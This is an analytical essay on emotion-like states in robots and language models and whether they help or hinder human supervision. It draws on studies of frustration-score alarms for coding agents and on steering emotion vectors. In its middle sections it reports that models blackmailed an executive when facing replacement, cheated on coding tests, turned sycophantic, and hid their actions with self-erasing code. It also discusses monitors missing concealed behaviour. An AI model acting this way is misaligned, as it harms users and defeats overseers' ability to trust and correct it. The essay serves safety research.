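In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, two people sometimes wandered towards a hole in the middle, and the researchers could not prove that neither would fall in. One never did, but the other fell in about 72% of the time. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, so by the time it detected the danger, the hole lay between it and the second person. Its program chose correctly among the results it predicted, but none of its remaining moves could save that person.

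Later work put a similar design on a real humanoid robot, with a second robot playing the human. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, report that an earlier version combined everything into one score for each option. They dropped the score because people found it hard to understand and it made verification difficult. A score that can take any value creates too many cases for model checking to handle. The new version compares options by criteria in a fixed order, starting with how close each option leaves the human to danger.

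This counts against the home-care robot's concern variable, which combines thuds, silences and perhaps smoke alarms into a single total. Bremner and colleagues also got a readable record without such a variable. Their robot's "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, stores the options the robot considered, their scores and the rule that decided between them.

Bremner and colleagues' robot still relies on some numbers. It treats two options as equally good if both keep the human far enough from danger, which meant 1.5 metres in the experiments. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are part of the robot's ethics, because they help determine when it will break a law. But a carer can measure 1.5 metres with a tape, which she can't do with a concern value of 0.7.

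The verified robots in these papers use distances, harm scores and ranked rules, and none has an affect variable. Kaptein's emotion framework includes a proof, done by hand, but it concerns efficiency. It shows that an agent ends up with the same emotions whether it recalculates them after every change in its beliefs and goals or once after several changes, as long as each change concerns a different fact.

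Engineers could still verify some properties of an affect variable. In a restrict-only design, a model checker could confirm that no level of guilt lets the robot take an action it otherwise couldn't. In a permitting design, it could confirm that the robot enters the bedroom only when concern is at least 0.7. It could not confirm that concern reaches 0.7 only when the woman needs help, because that depends on what happens behind the door and how well the appraisal code interprets it. Bremner and colleagues accept a similar limit for their own robot, saying that a proof can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

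### The house that would not evacuate

A machine's reasons may be wrong even when anyone can read them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give an example from their own work, a smart home that controls the lights and can tell people to leave. They gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use energy. They applied the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one.

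The designers wanted the house to evacuate people whenever there was a fire. At night, people needed the lights on to find their way out. But having the lights on counted as a bad effect, and because it was also the means of getting people to safety, the principle ruled it out. The house therefore did not try to evacuate anyone.

This example had only two values, and the program did exactly what the values and the principle required. The designers had misunderstood how the principle would apply. They could not agree on a solution, although Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating energy use as a later consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a step towards the residents' safety.

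Dennis and Fisher conclude that engineers have to check both whether the program correctly implements its ethical rules and whether those rules give acceptable answers in situations where people already know what should happen. For example, they checked that an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing would use a public road only if no empty field was available. The designer of the home-care robot could require that it never stay silent in the hall after a fall, whatever its concern, guilt or mood. Designers can misunderstand an affect variable with a decay rate, a ceiling and several inputs in more ways than the two values in the smart home, so it needs more of these tests.

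### A small change to a helpful robot

Someone may also change a robot after its designer has tested it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a robot helped a player, represented by a second robot, choose the correct button of two. It predicted the player's choice and stepped in if the player was about to make a mistake. A very small change to how the robot valued the results made it compete with the player, and another made it mislead the player for no benefit to itself.

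The change could be so small because a robot needs much the same knowledge to help people as to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server before operating, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent this kind of misuse and that regulation and law are needed.

Their robot had no affect variable, but an empathy variable would be a similarly easy target, since much of how the robot treats people would depend on it. Watching the value might not expose the tampering. If somebody changed how the robot uses the value, the carer's screen could still show 0.8 while the robot behaved quite differently. She would have to rely on someone to check the code for unauthorised changes and repeat the original tests on the robot in the home.

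### A frustration score for coding agents

Two papers from June 2026 give the most detailed account of using an affect variable for supervision. They are about coding agents, language models that repair software by reading files, editing them and running tests. A coding agent can waste hours repeating a failed repair, so its supervisor needs to know when to interrupt.

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) proposes a simulated emotional state as a signal for when to intervene. A program called HEART stores 18 emotions as numbers from 0 to 1, and eight hand-specified rules convert each of the agent's actions into changes in those numbers. Modgil uses them to estimate how a human developer would feel after the same events and does not suggest that the agent feels anything. Frustration has a resting value of 0.10 and a half-life of 150 seconds. The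 program recommends a pause when frustration is at 0.7 or above.

Modgil first applied this to recordings of five attempts to fix bugs in an astronomy software library.

| Actions in the run | Actions before frustration reached 0.7 | Share of actions on which the pause alarm fired |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 12 | 79.7% |
| 56 | 15 | 73.2% |
| 44 | 21 | 52.3% |
| 31 | 13 | 58.1% |
| 28 | 17 | 39.3% |

Once frustration reached 0.7, it never fell below that level, and the alarm fired on every remaining action. Frustration hit its ceiling of 1 in all five runs. Two other alarms, one for confusion and one for the sum of five negative emotions, behaved similarly. Together, the three alarms fired on 39% to 83% of actions. A supervisor receiving that many warnings would probably soon ignore them.

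According to the first version of the paper, the agents were at fault because they built up frustration faster than it could decay and showed no sign of the recovery one would expect from a person who takes a break or rethinks the problem.

### The decay that never ran

Both parts of that explanation were wrong. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) reports that the program always registered zero time between actions, so frustration had never decayed. In one run, 43 actions produced no emotional change. Frustration should have drifted down during them, but all 18 values stayed exactly the same.

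In the corrected version of the first paper, Modgil describes a separate fault in the eight rules. None of them could lower frustration or any other emotion. All 221 changes they produced in the five runs were increases. If an agent wrote that it was rethinking its approach, the relevant rule increased its confusion. A simple word search found language suggesting recovery in 21 of the 218 actions, which the score could not reflect.

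Frustration could therefore only rise, however well the agent was doing. The alarm rates in the table are correct, but they describe the scoring program and are not evidence of whether coding agents recover from difficulty. The program had passed all 306 of its automated tests, and repeating the calculations gave identical alarm rates because the same faults were present each time.

### The same agent at nine speeds

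Modgil then investigated what the score would have done if decay had worked. The recordings did not include the time between actions, so Modgil replayed 20 runs, including the original five, with nine different gaps from 0 to 600 seconds. The score followed a simple equation:

new score = what remains of the old score after decay + whatever the latest action adds

Frustration decays with elapsed time, but additions to it depend on the agent's actions. Little decays between additions when the agent acts quickly, but most of an addition may be gone before the next one when it acts slowly. The last column of the table is for an alternative alarm that fires when frustration rises past 0.7, rather than whenever it is above that level.

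| Seconds between actions | Runs in which frustration reached 0.7 | Typical number of ordinary alarms per run | Typical number of rising-edge alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary alarm was on almost constantly after frustration first reached 0.7 when gaps were up to one second long, but it was almost silent when they were 60 seconds or longer. The agents took the same actions and made the same mistakes in every row.

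A short calculation explains the pattern. To keep frustration at 0.7, each action must add back on average what decay removes before the next one:

average addition per action ≥ (1 − 2^(−gap ÷ half-life)) × (threshold − resting value)

With a threshold of 0.7 and a resting value of 0.10, the last bracket is 0.6. A gap of one second requires an average addition of about 0.003, and a gap of 60 seconds requires about 0.145. The average addition in these runs was between 0.015 and 0.036, well above the requirement for a one-second gap but well below that for a 60-second gap.

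The formula predicts that the alarm will switch from nearly constant to nearly silent at a gap between 5.6 and 13.4 seconds. This is roughly right, but the exact prediction was correct for only 8 of the 20 runs. Errors often come in bursts, which can push the score over the threshold even when the average is low.

Modgil also timed five live runs with a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini. The typical gap between actions was 1.53 seconds, well within the range where the alarm rarely stops. But according to the correction, a commercial system with more capable models acted more slowly, and its score never reached the ceiling in its shorter sessions. An agent that has to wait for a person to approve each step could easily be slow enough to silence the alarm, although Modgil did not measure one.

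The home-care robot could develop a related fault. Its concern loses a tenth of its value at every update, and it updates once a minute. Suppose a technician installs a faster processor that updates once a second, but leaves the decay factor at 0.9. The 0.5 of concern from the thud then shrinks to less than 0.001 within a minute. The unanswered call raises concern only to about 0.3, so the robot stays in the hall, even though nobody has changed the threshold, the appraisals or the rule about the bedroom.

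### The same failure without emotions

To find out whether the emotions were responsible, Modgil built a score with only one variable. It rises by 0.15 whenever an action produces an error, decays with the same half-life of 150 seconds, and sounds an alarm at 0.7. It doesn't use HEART, the eight rules or any other emotion. This score failed in the same way. It was stuck above the threshold in all 20 runs when no time passed between actions, and never reached it when the gap was 60 seconds or more.

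The problem therefore comes from combining a decay measured in seconds with evidence that arrives once per action, not from calling the score "frustration".

Modgil also tried a detector that ignores time, based on a method engineers have used since the 1950s to detect changes in a process. After each action, it adds 1 to a running total if there was an error, then subtracts 0.10 either way. The total can't fall below zero, and the alarm fires when it is at least 1. This detector gave identical results at all nine speeds.

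The detector was consistent, but not obviously useful. Modgil reports that it typically raised 26 alarms in runs of only 25 to 59 actions. Between 9% and 64% of the actions in a run produced an error, and whenever the rate stays above 10%, the total keeps climbing. This kind of detector also ignores time, which would be a mistake in a home. It would treat three groans in a minute, which are a reason to call for help, the same as three groans in a week, which may be nothing unusual, if the same number of other events came between them.

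### One alarm instead of twenty-five

The rising-edge alarm reduced the constant warnings. It uses hysteresis, so after it fires at 0.7, it can't fire again until frustration has dropped below 0.5 and risen back past 0.7. A few actions must also pass between alarms. In one live run of 32 actions, the ordinary alarm was on for 25 of them, while the rising-edge alarm fired once, when frustration jumped from 0.603 to 0.750. With the same threshold and frustration score as the ordinary alarm, it fired no more than three times per run in any of Modgil's tests.

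With a rising-edge alarm, a carer gets one message when the robot's concern becomes high, rather than a new message every minute until it falls. But a carer who misses it won't get another while concern stays high, so the robot should also keep showing its current state and contact someone else if the carer doesn't reply. The rising-edge alarm also can't detect problems that the score misses. When there were long gaps between actions, frustration rarely or never reached 0.7, so both alarms were silent.

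### No agreed moment to interrupt

One well-timed alarm would be valuable, but Modgil had trouble establishing when it should sound. Three trained people, working independently from the same written instructions, read a run of 56 actions and marked where someone should have stepped in. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action had marks from all three people, and only six had marks from two.

Modgil measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The three together scored 0.047. The best pair scored 0.349 and the worst −0.181. One person at first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, so Modgil discarded those answers, explained that interruptions should be rare, and asked for a new set.

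The three people disagreed, so Modgil had no reliable answer against which to judge the alarms, though one run and three people can't show that supervisors never agree. The rising-edge alarm gives fewer warnings, but nobody has shown that it gives them when a supervisor would want them. Language models were no better as judges of the same run. GPT-5.4-mini never recommended an interruption, and Claude marked 6 actions in one attempt and 13 in another with the same settings. Newer models might be more consistent, but there would still be no agreed human judgment to compare them with.

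Carers should agree more easily in the bedroom case, because most would want to know about a fall. They may find it much harder to agree on how many small intrusions should lead to a review of the robot's guilt, or how long the robot should wait before reporting that the woman seems sad. A designer could ask several carers to mark the same recordings before choosing a threshold. If they disagree as much as Modgil's annotators did, no threshold will satisfy them all.

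### Checking the number before trusting it

Modgil could find the faults because HEART is explicit. Its documented half-life was 150 seconds, so anyone could calculate how far frustration should fall during a quiet period and compare that with the record. The rules were also short enough to read, and counting their outputs showed that none was negative. No designer specifies a half-life for an emotion-like state inside a language model, so an auditor would not know what value to expect.

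However, the paper's first version had already presented the wrong explanation alongside the numbers. A chart of frustration climbing to 1 and staying there is easy to read and fits a familiar story about someone who is stuck and getting angrier. The variable's name probably made this story more convincing. Seeing the number did not help until Modgil checked how the program produced it.

None of these studies compared how well people predict a machine's next action with and without access to an affect variable. In a fairly simple experiment, carers could watch recordings of the robot in the hall, some with its concern on the screen and some with a plain list of recent events, and predict whether it will enter. If they predicted as well with the list, the variable would not be helping them predict the robot, though it might still help engineers find faults.

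A designer can also test the variable before a carer has to rely on it. If concern starts at 0.8 and the house stays quiet for seven minutes, concern should fall to about 0.38. If the woman then calls out that she is fine, it should fall further. HEART would have failed both tests, because its decay never ran and it had no rule for lowering concern after good news.

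## Do the emotion-like states inside language models work better than designed ones?

Modgil could find the faults in the frustration score because somebody had written down how it should behave. Language models also contain states that work somewhat like emotions, but these formed during training and researchers found them afterwards. A home-care robot that ran on a language model might therefore have something like concern even if no designer had chosen a threshold, decay rate or formula for it.

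### A direction in a list of numbers

Unlike a designed variable, an emotion-like state in a language model doesn't have its own place in memory. For each token (a word or part of a word) the model processes, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, each list has 5,376 numbers, and researchers don't expect any single number to represent fear or guilt.

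Researchers look for a direction, which is a pattern across the network's whole list of activations. Suppose a tiny network has three activations and the pattern for desperation is (1, 0, 1). To measure desperation, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the results. Activations of 2, −1 and 3 give a reading of 5. To strengthen desperation, the researcher adds some of the pattern to the activations. Adding half of it gives 2.5, −1 and 3.5, which raises the reading to 6. Researchers call this steering, and they can also subtract the pattern to weaken desperation.

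The researcher starts with the word "desperation" and looks for a pattern that goes with it, so the label may be wrong even if the pattern is real and steering with it changes what the model does.

### How Anthropic found 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched for such patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations on the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

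The resulting patterns, called emotion vectors, respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reports taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the team raised the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg but kept the cheerful tone, the "terrified" reading rose sharply just before the model's reply. This resembles appraisal because the reading depends on what the event means. The home-care robot's hand-specified appraisal code could do the same only for events its designer had thought of.

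Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model during tests of misconduct. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. In another test, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests no honest solution can pass. It can admit this or cheat, for example with a shortcut that works only on the test cases.

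The table shows how often the model misbehaved. The added or subtracted pattern was 5% as large as the model's typical activations in the first two columns of results, and up to 10% as large in the last column.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on one coding task | Cheating across seven coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% | – |
| More desperate | 72% | 100% | about 70% |
| Less desperate | 0% | 0% | about 5% |
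| More calm | 0% | 0% | about 10% |
| Less calm | 66% | 100% | about 65% |

These large effects support the claim that the vectors influence conduct, but they don't show that calm is always safer. In a third test, adding calm, happiness or love made the model more sycophantic (it agreed with users when it should have corrected them), while subtracting these emotions made it harsh. When one user claimed to paint events before they happened, the model with extra love called the paintings "a profound gift". With much less calm, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

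A small increase in anger made the model blackmail more often, but a large increase made it blackmail less often, because it emailed the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten the executive with. A supervisor who counted only blackmail would have wrongly concluded that extreme anger made the model safer.

### Desperation without desperate words

When the team increased desperation in the coding test, the model cheated more often, but its reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion. When they reduced calm, it also cheated more, but its reasoning included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT" and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. In the blackmail test, extra desperation made the reasoning visibly frantic. A supervisor who reads only the text would therefore catch some of these changes and miss others.

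This is the best reason to look inside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is in use and having a person review its work when desperation or anger is unusually high. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from Stanford, also favours "a kind of psychiatric monitoring".

But a high reading may not concern the model's own role. In the blackmail test, the desperation reading rose sharply when the model read the executive's plea to keep the affair secret, before it had planned anything. The same vectors respond to the assistant, the user and fictional characters. The team found one set of patterns for whoever is speaking and another for the other person in the conversation, but none specific to the assistant. A home-care robot might therefore set off its own alarm by reading a sad novel aloud to the woman.

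The readings also don't last the way a stored concern value does. They follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the model can use earlier text to reactivate an emotion. To find a more lasting state, the team trained a classifier to choose among 15 emotions. It identified a character's hidden emotion 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, the passages that triggered it most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples, and its test accuracy doesn't show that its labels are reliable in use.

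### Do other models have them?

Other researchers have found similar patterns in open models, but with much less evidence about misconduct. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeated the first part of the work on Llama 3.1 8B, noting that Anthropic had studied a single closed model and had not released its code. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) found a good-news direction in three small models. Subtracting it made the valence of 70% to 84% of neutral prompts more negative, but this is a change in tone, not conduct.

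*Gemotions*, a self-published replication on Gemma 4 31B, covered all 171 emotions. As in Claude, the vectors differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was. The blackmail results were far weaker. In 100 trials per condition, the model blackmailed 86% of the time without steering, 89% with extra desperation, 91% with less calm and 82% with more calm. These differences are in the expected direction, but even the gap between 82% and 91% would arise by chance in more than one experiment in twenty, so they don't establish that steering changed how often this model blackmails. The 86% starting rate also left little room for an increase.

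*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models. The reading for the target emotion moved as expected in all of them, but with similar steering strengths it changed by less than 20 in one model and by more than 7,000 in another. Most of this difference came from how each model arranges its activations, not from how strongly it represents emotion. So a supervisor couldn't copy an alarm threshold from one model to another, and might have to choose a new one after every update.

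### Desperation or a lack of options

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the vectors may track situations instead of emotions. People use emotional language to describe being trapped, so a pattern for "an agent running out of options" would also show up in stories about desperate characters. If so, the situation drives the conduct, and the emotion vector picks up only part of the situation.

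Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Its desperation reading rose as it failed and dropped when it settled on a trivial trick. Readings for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks these readings fit a change from "stuck" to "finishing the job" better than an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel relieved when they wrongly believe they have solved a problem, so this argument isn't decisive.

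In tests where Mythos Preview could take destructive actions, positive emotion vectors made such actions more common and negative ones made them rarer. A supervisor who treated every negative reading as a sign of danger and every positive one as a sign of safety would therefore sometimes misjudge the risk. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had a similar restraining effect to one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both make the model more careful.

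The system card also describes the model hiding what it had done, in one case with code that erased itself. Anthropic analyzed these episodes with a different tool, which breaks activations into features without starting from a list of emotions, and found features for concealment and avoiding suspicion. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to the same episodes. If the vectors' activations don't change while the concealment features are active, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the conduct that matters most.

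In the coding test, extra desperation made the model cheat more while its tone stayed composed. Peiris therefore overstates one part of the case by writing that it changed the model's tone but not its conduct. Steering changes something that affects conduct, even if "desperation" is a poor name for it. The name still matters to a carer who has to use it to guess what the robot will do next.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the word "emotion" for a different reason. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross find no comparable set of changes in Claude. They also point out that the same human emotion produces different brain activity on different occasions, so a consistent fear vector looks to them more like a learned concept of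 fear than fear itself.

The consistency they object to would help a supervisor, who needs the same reading to mean the same thing each time. Their other point would matter more to a designer who wants a fear state to make a robot drop the laundry and concentrate on the thud. But Sofroniew and colleagues reported no test of whether steering narrows what the model attends to, so that question remains open.

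The dispute is about what these states do, not whether the model feels them. Sofroniew and colleagues call them "functional emotions" and say their results don't imply subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross wouldn't require conscious feeling either. They would accept that a language model had emotions if its processing changed in the right ways.

### An emotion added to a dilemma

Anyone can add emotional wording to a prompt, without the access to a model's activations that steering requires. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested how much such wording affects models' moral judgments. They used GPT-5.1 to add an emotion to short first-person descriptions of moral situations without changing the act, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

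On 4,678 everyday situations about which people disagree, positive emotions usually raised the models' ratings of how acceptable the act was, and negative emotions lowered them in most models. The largest average changes were an increase of 1.21 points and a decrease of 1.15, both in Qwen-3-8B.

A second set of situations, with clearer answers, contained groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect dinner from a boyfriend because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. Saim and Jiang counted a reversal when the unreasonable claims in a group received higher ratings than the reasonable ones.

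| Model | Reversals with a positive emotion | Reversals with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4% | 3% |

The often-quoted figure of 20% comes from one small model. The most capable models reversed only 3% or 4% of groups, but even that rate is a concern for a robot that makes many such judgements a day.

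Four people rated 100 of the everyday situations for comparison. Their average was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one, so they didn't show the pattern found in most of the models. GPT-5.1's average changes, +0.12 and −0.24, were about as small as theirs. Negative emotions lowered one person's average by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85. Four people are too few to establish how humans generally respond, and they didn't rate the claims used to count reversals.

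Some of the models' changes may also be sensible. Remorse made the models judge acts more acceptable even though it is unpleasant, perhaps because a remorseful person has recognised a wrong. Compassion produced the largest increases in acceptability of any positive emotion. But if the home-care robot asked a small model whether to grant a request, the nephew who wants a camera in the woman's bedroom could improve his chances by writing that he was asking "out of compassion".

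The emotion in this experiment belongs to the person in the story. Saim and Jiang did not measure the models' activations, so their results don't show that an emotion-like state inside the models caused the change. The models could have learned that people judge remorseful narrators more kindly.

### Paying to punish

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked models about their own emotions. They compared 4,068 simulated participants, run on four language models, with 1,159 people in a game about fairness. One player splits 30 points with another, either equally or by keeping up to 20. An observer with 10 points then decides whether to give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. The observer gains nothing by doing so. Before and after deciding, the observer reports how pleasant and how intense their emotions are.

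People punished more when the division was less fair and less when punishment was more expensive. Overall, the models punished more often than people did, and they punished a 16 to 14 split almost as severely as a 20 to 10 split. They also responded less to the price, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more. In the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the link from unfairness to punishment through reported emotion grew stronger as the price rose, whereas in people it grew weaker.

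In a second experiment, some participants didn't have to report their emotions. Asking for a report increased punishment in both people and models, and every model except o3-mini showed a larger increase than people did. To check whether any question would have this effect, Liu and colleagues gave some participants a maths problem instead. They give the result of that comparison only for people, so the models may have been responding partly to the extra prompt. All four models date from May 2025 or earlier, and the two reasoning models were closer to people than the others, so newer models may weigh costs better.

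The reports were numbers the models wrote in their answers, not readings of their activations, and asking for them changed what the models did. If a carer asked the robot to rate its anger before it decided whether to report a rude visitor, the robot might be more likely to report the visitor. Reading activations avoids this because a monitor can do it without adding anything to the prompt.

### Found and designed states compared

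An emotion vector has no written floor, ceiling or denominator, so a robot wouldn't enter the bedroom because a formula had divided by a guilt value of zero. Extreme values can still change behavior abruptly, as when strong anger led a model to expose information publicly instead of using it for blackmail. A supervisor who wants an alarm also has to choose a threshold, and the alarm could switch on and off repeatedly because the readings change from one token to the next. Averaging the readings over time would help, but somebody has to decide how quickly old ones should fade, which is the decay problem again.

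A robot's behavior is harder to predict from an emotion-like state found inside a language model than from a designed one. Engineers can prove that a designed guilt value only removes options, because they can list every line of code that uses it. They have no such list for desperation in a language model, where the same pattern can affect an email, a piece of code and the tone of an apology.

This also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the neighbour caused the thud, the carer can reset the designed concern value to zero, and only the decisions that use it will change. Adding calm to a language model might keep the robot out of the bedroom but also make it agree more readily with the nephew. But the found state can respond to dangers that no designer anticipated, such as the overdose, and a carer can see which words raised the state.

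Agents can game designed scores, as the loopholes in DECIDE-SIM's guilt score suggest. With an emotion-like state found inside a model, the training process could create the problem directly. If a designer penalises the robot whenever its desperation reading is high, training might make desperation rarer, or it might move the same information into a pattern that the monitor doesn't detect. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly warn that penalising emotional expression could teach a model to conceal its internal states, and that this habit might spread to other kinds of dishonesty. They didn't test this, so nobody knows how likely it is, but the risk is a good reason to use the readings to detect problems rather than to train the model.

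Present evidence suggests that the emotion-like states found inside language models are more promising as warnings than as controls. They can reveal pressure that doesn't show in the text, and a false alarm wastes only some of a person's time. Letting a high reading suspend the bedroom rule would be much riskier, because nobody has established what the reading means across the situations a robot would meet.

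### Emotion without character

Even an accurate reading of a model's emotion-like state describes only the present moment. Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that language models have emotion-like states that influence their conduct but lack the stable character that would make it dependable. Zare draws on Aristotle's distinction between a person who acts well despite a contrary desire and one whose feelings and reasons agree. Both may act the same way now, but they may act differently under greater pressure or when nobody is watching.

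Zare sets three conditions for character. The agent must have something at stake, such as a battery that really runs out, because an empty battery will affect it even when a sentence about a low battery would not. Its past must change how it evaluates new events, and looking up past events in a log isn't enough. It must also have a lasting model of itself and its values that a new prompt can't simply replace.

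By these standards, a robot that stores a note about last week's intrusion doesn't yet have anything like lasting guilt. It would need to treat the next closed door differently even when it isn't given the note.

Zare argues for these conditions but doesn't demonstrate that character requires them, and acknowledges that they wouldn't make an agent good. The first condition could make the home-care robot worse. A robot with a stake in keeping its battery charged might leave the hall to recharge while the woman lay on the floor, and the blackmail test shows that a model may resort to blackmail when it faces replacement.

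The proposed test of character is more useful to a designer than the conditions. Researchers would steer a model away from its usual state for a while, stop, and see whether its behavior recovers in situations that don't remind it of the rules. They would do the same with a second model that behaves identically in ordinary tests, but only because its prompt tells it to. If both recover equally well, the test hasn't distinguished a stable disposition from obedience to a prompt.

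Researchers could raise the home-care robot's desperation during a day of simulated emergencies, then remove the added desperation and check whether the robot goes back to knocking. They would have to judge separately whether the robot's usual behaviour is acceptable, since a robot that habitually walked in uninvited would return to that habit just as reliably.

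## Would another way of handling exceptions be safer?

A designer could leave out emotion-like states, but the home-care robot would still have to decide when to enter a closed bedroom without permission. It could rank its rules, follow a model of when people accept rule-breaking, hand the decision to a person, or use judgement it learned from written reasons during training.

### Faults that any design would have

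Removing the affect variable won't remove every fault. In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage argued that no method of building ethics into a machine can guarantee good behaviour in a complex environment. The machine has limited knowledge and computing power, its principles may conflict, and its designers may have given it the wrong ones. He thought such methods could still be useful in some settings, alongside other safeguards.

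Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* that hand-written rules fail when they are too general for an unusual case, and that systems that learn from examples fail when the exception looks nothing like those examples.

Suppose the woman has broken her hip, but the robot identifies the thud as a dropped suitcase. Its concern stays low, so it remains in the hall. It would be unfair to blame the affect variable for this, because the alternatives would fail too. Ranked rules would give the robot no reason to rescue anyone, a robot that defers to people would see nothing to ask about, and well-trained judgement would start from the same false belief.

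Other faults do come from keeping a running total. The robot's concern faded while it finished the laundry, and burnt toast in the kitchen counted towards its decision to enter the bedroom. A fair comparison has to check whether an alternative removes faults like these and which new ones it introduces.

### Ranked rules

With ranked rules, no number of breaches of a lower rule can outweigh one breach of a higher rule. A proposed "conscience calculator" for future AI systems works this way, sorting actions that would trouble a human conscience into two main levels. Murder is on the upper level and lying is on the lower one, so a lifetime of lies would still count as less bad than one murder. Within a level, the calculator would compare breaches by weight, using formulas that nobody has written yet.

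The ranking replaces concern. Walking in without permission is disrespectful, a lower-level breach. Failing to save the life of someone right in front of you, when helping would take little sacrifice, is an upper-level breach. So if the woman is dying, the robot goes in, no matter how often she has complained about intrusions. A smoke alarm in the kitchen gives the robot no reason to enter the bedroom, because the robot doesn't add unrelated events together.

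However, the closed door makes it unclear which level failing to save the woman belongs on. The proposal puts failing to save someone "right in front of you" on the upper level and failing to save someone you don't directly experience on the lower one. The robot has heard the woman fall but can't see her. If hearing her counts as direct experience, the robot goes in. If it doesn't, both breaches are on the lower level, and the robot needs the missing formulas to choose between them. The proposal also leaves the definition of "directly experience" for later.

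A list can also lack a category. This one has no entry for invading someone's privacy, so the designer has to count it as disrespect, perhaps combined with other breaches. Filming the woman in bed might then rank as no worse than interrupting her.

Uncertain harms are even harder to handle. The strict ranking applies only to harms that are sure to happen. For risks, the proposal allows some weighing of harm against benefit, since people accept a small chance of killing someone whenever they drive, but it doesn't yet specify how much risk is acceptable. After the unanswered call, the robot estimated a 45% chance that the woman was hurt, so the ranking alone doesn't determine what it should do. If the designer applied the ranking to every risk, however small, the robot might stand beside her bed every night in case she stopped breathing, because no loss of privacy would outweigh even a slight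 chance of saving her life.

The boundary between minor and major pain has a similar problem. The proposal is to make it gradual. If a pain has a 1% chance of counting as major, 1% of its weight goes on the upper level and the rest on the lower one. But anything on the upper level outweighs everything on the lower level, so that 1% decides the outcome. The boundary is as sharp as before and has only moved to a milder pain. To prevent this, the designer must still set a threshold, for example by ignoring chances below 5%.

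A carer can read the list and see which breach determined the program's choice. Engineers can check that the program always follows the order, and Bremner and colleagues found ordered criteria easier to verify than a single combined score. But a clear order can still be a bad one. According to the proposal itself, an authoritarian government could rank disobedience to its commands as the worst breach.

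### What people accept in a queue

A designer could ask people when they would accept an exception, instead of only ranking the rules. Awad and colleagues did this for the rule against skipping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read stories from one setting: a deli (12 stories), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one deli story, a customer eating soup has dropped a spoon and wants another without queuing again.

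For each story, people answered yes or no to whether skipping the queue was acceptable. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how skipping would affect the people waiting and the person who skipped, and what the effect would be if everyone in that situation did the same.

Approval of skipping the queue varied by degrees from one story to the next, and was most closely related to what would happen if everyone did the same. How much the person skipping the queue would benefit made no detectable difference. One simple rule could not explain this pattern, because people following it would have largely agreed about each story. A more refined rule, that people may skip the queue if they don't want the main thing it is for, did not explain the pattern either.

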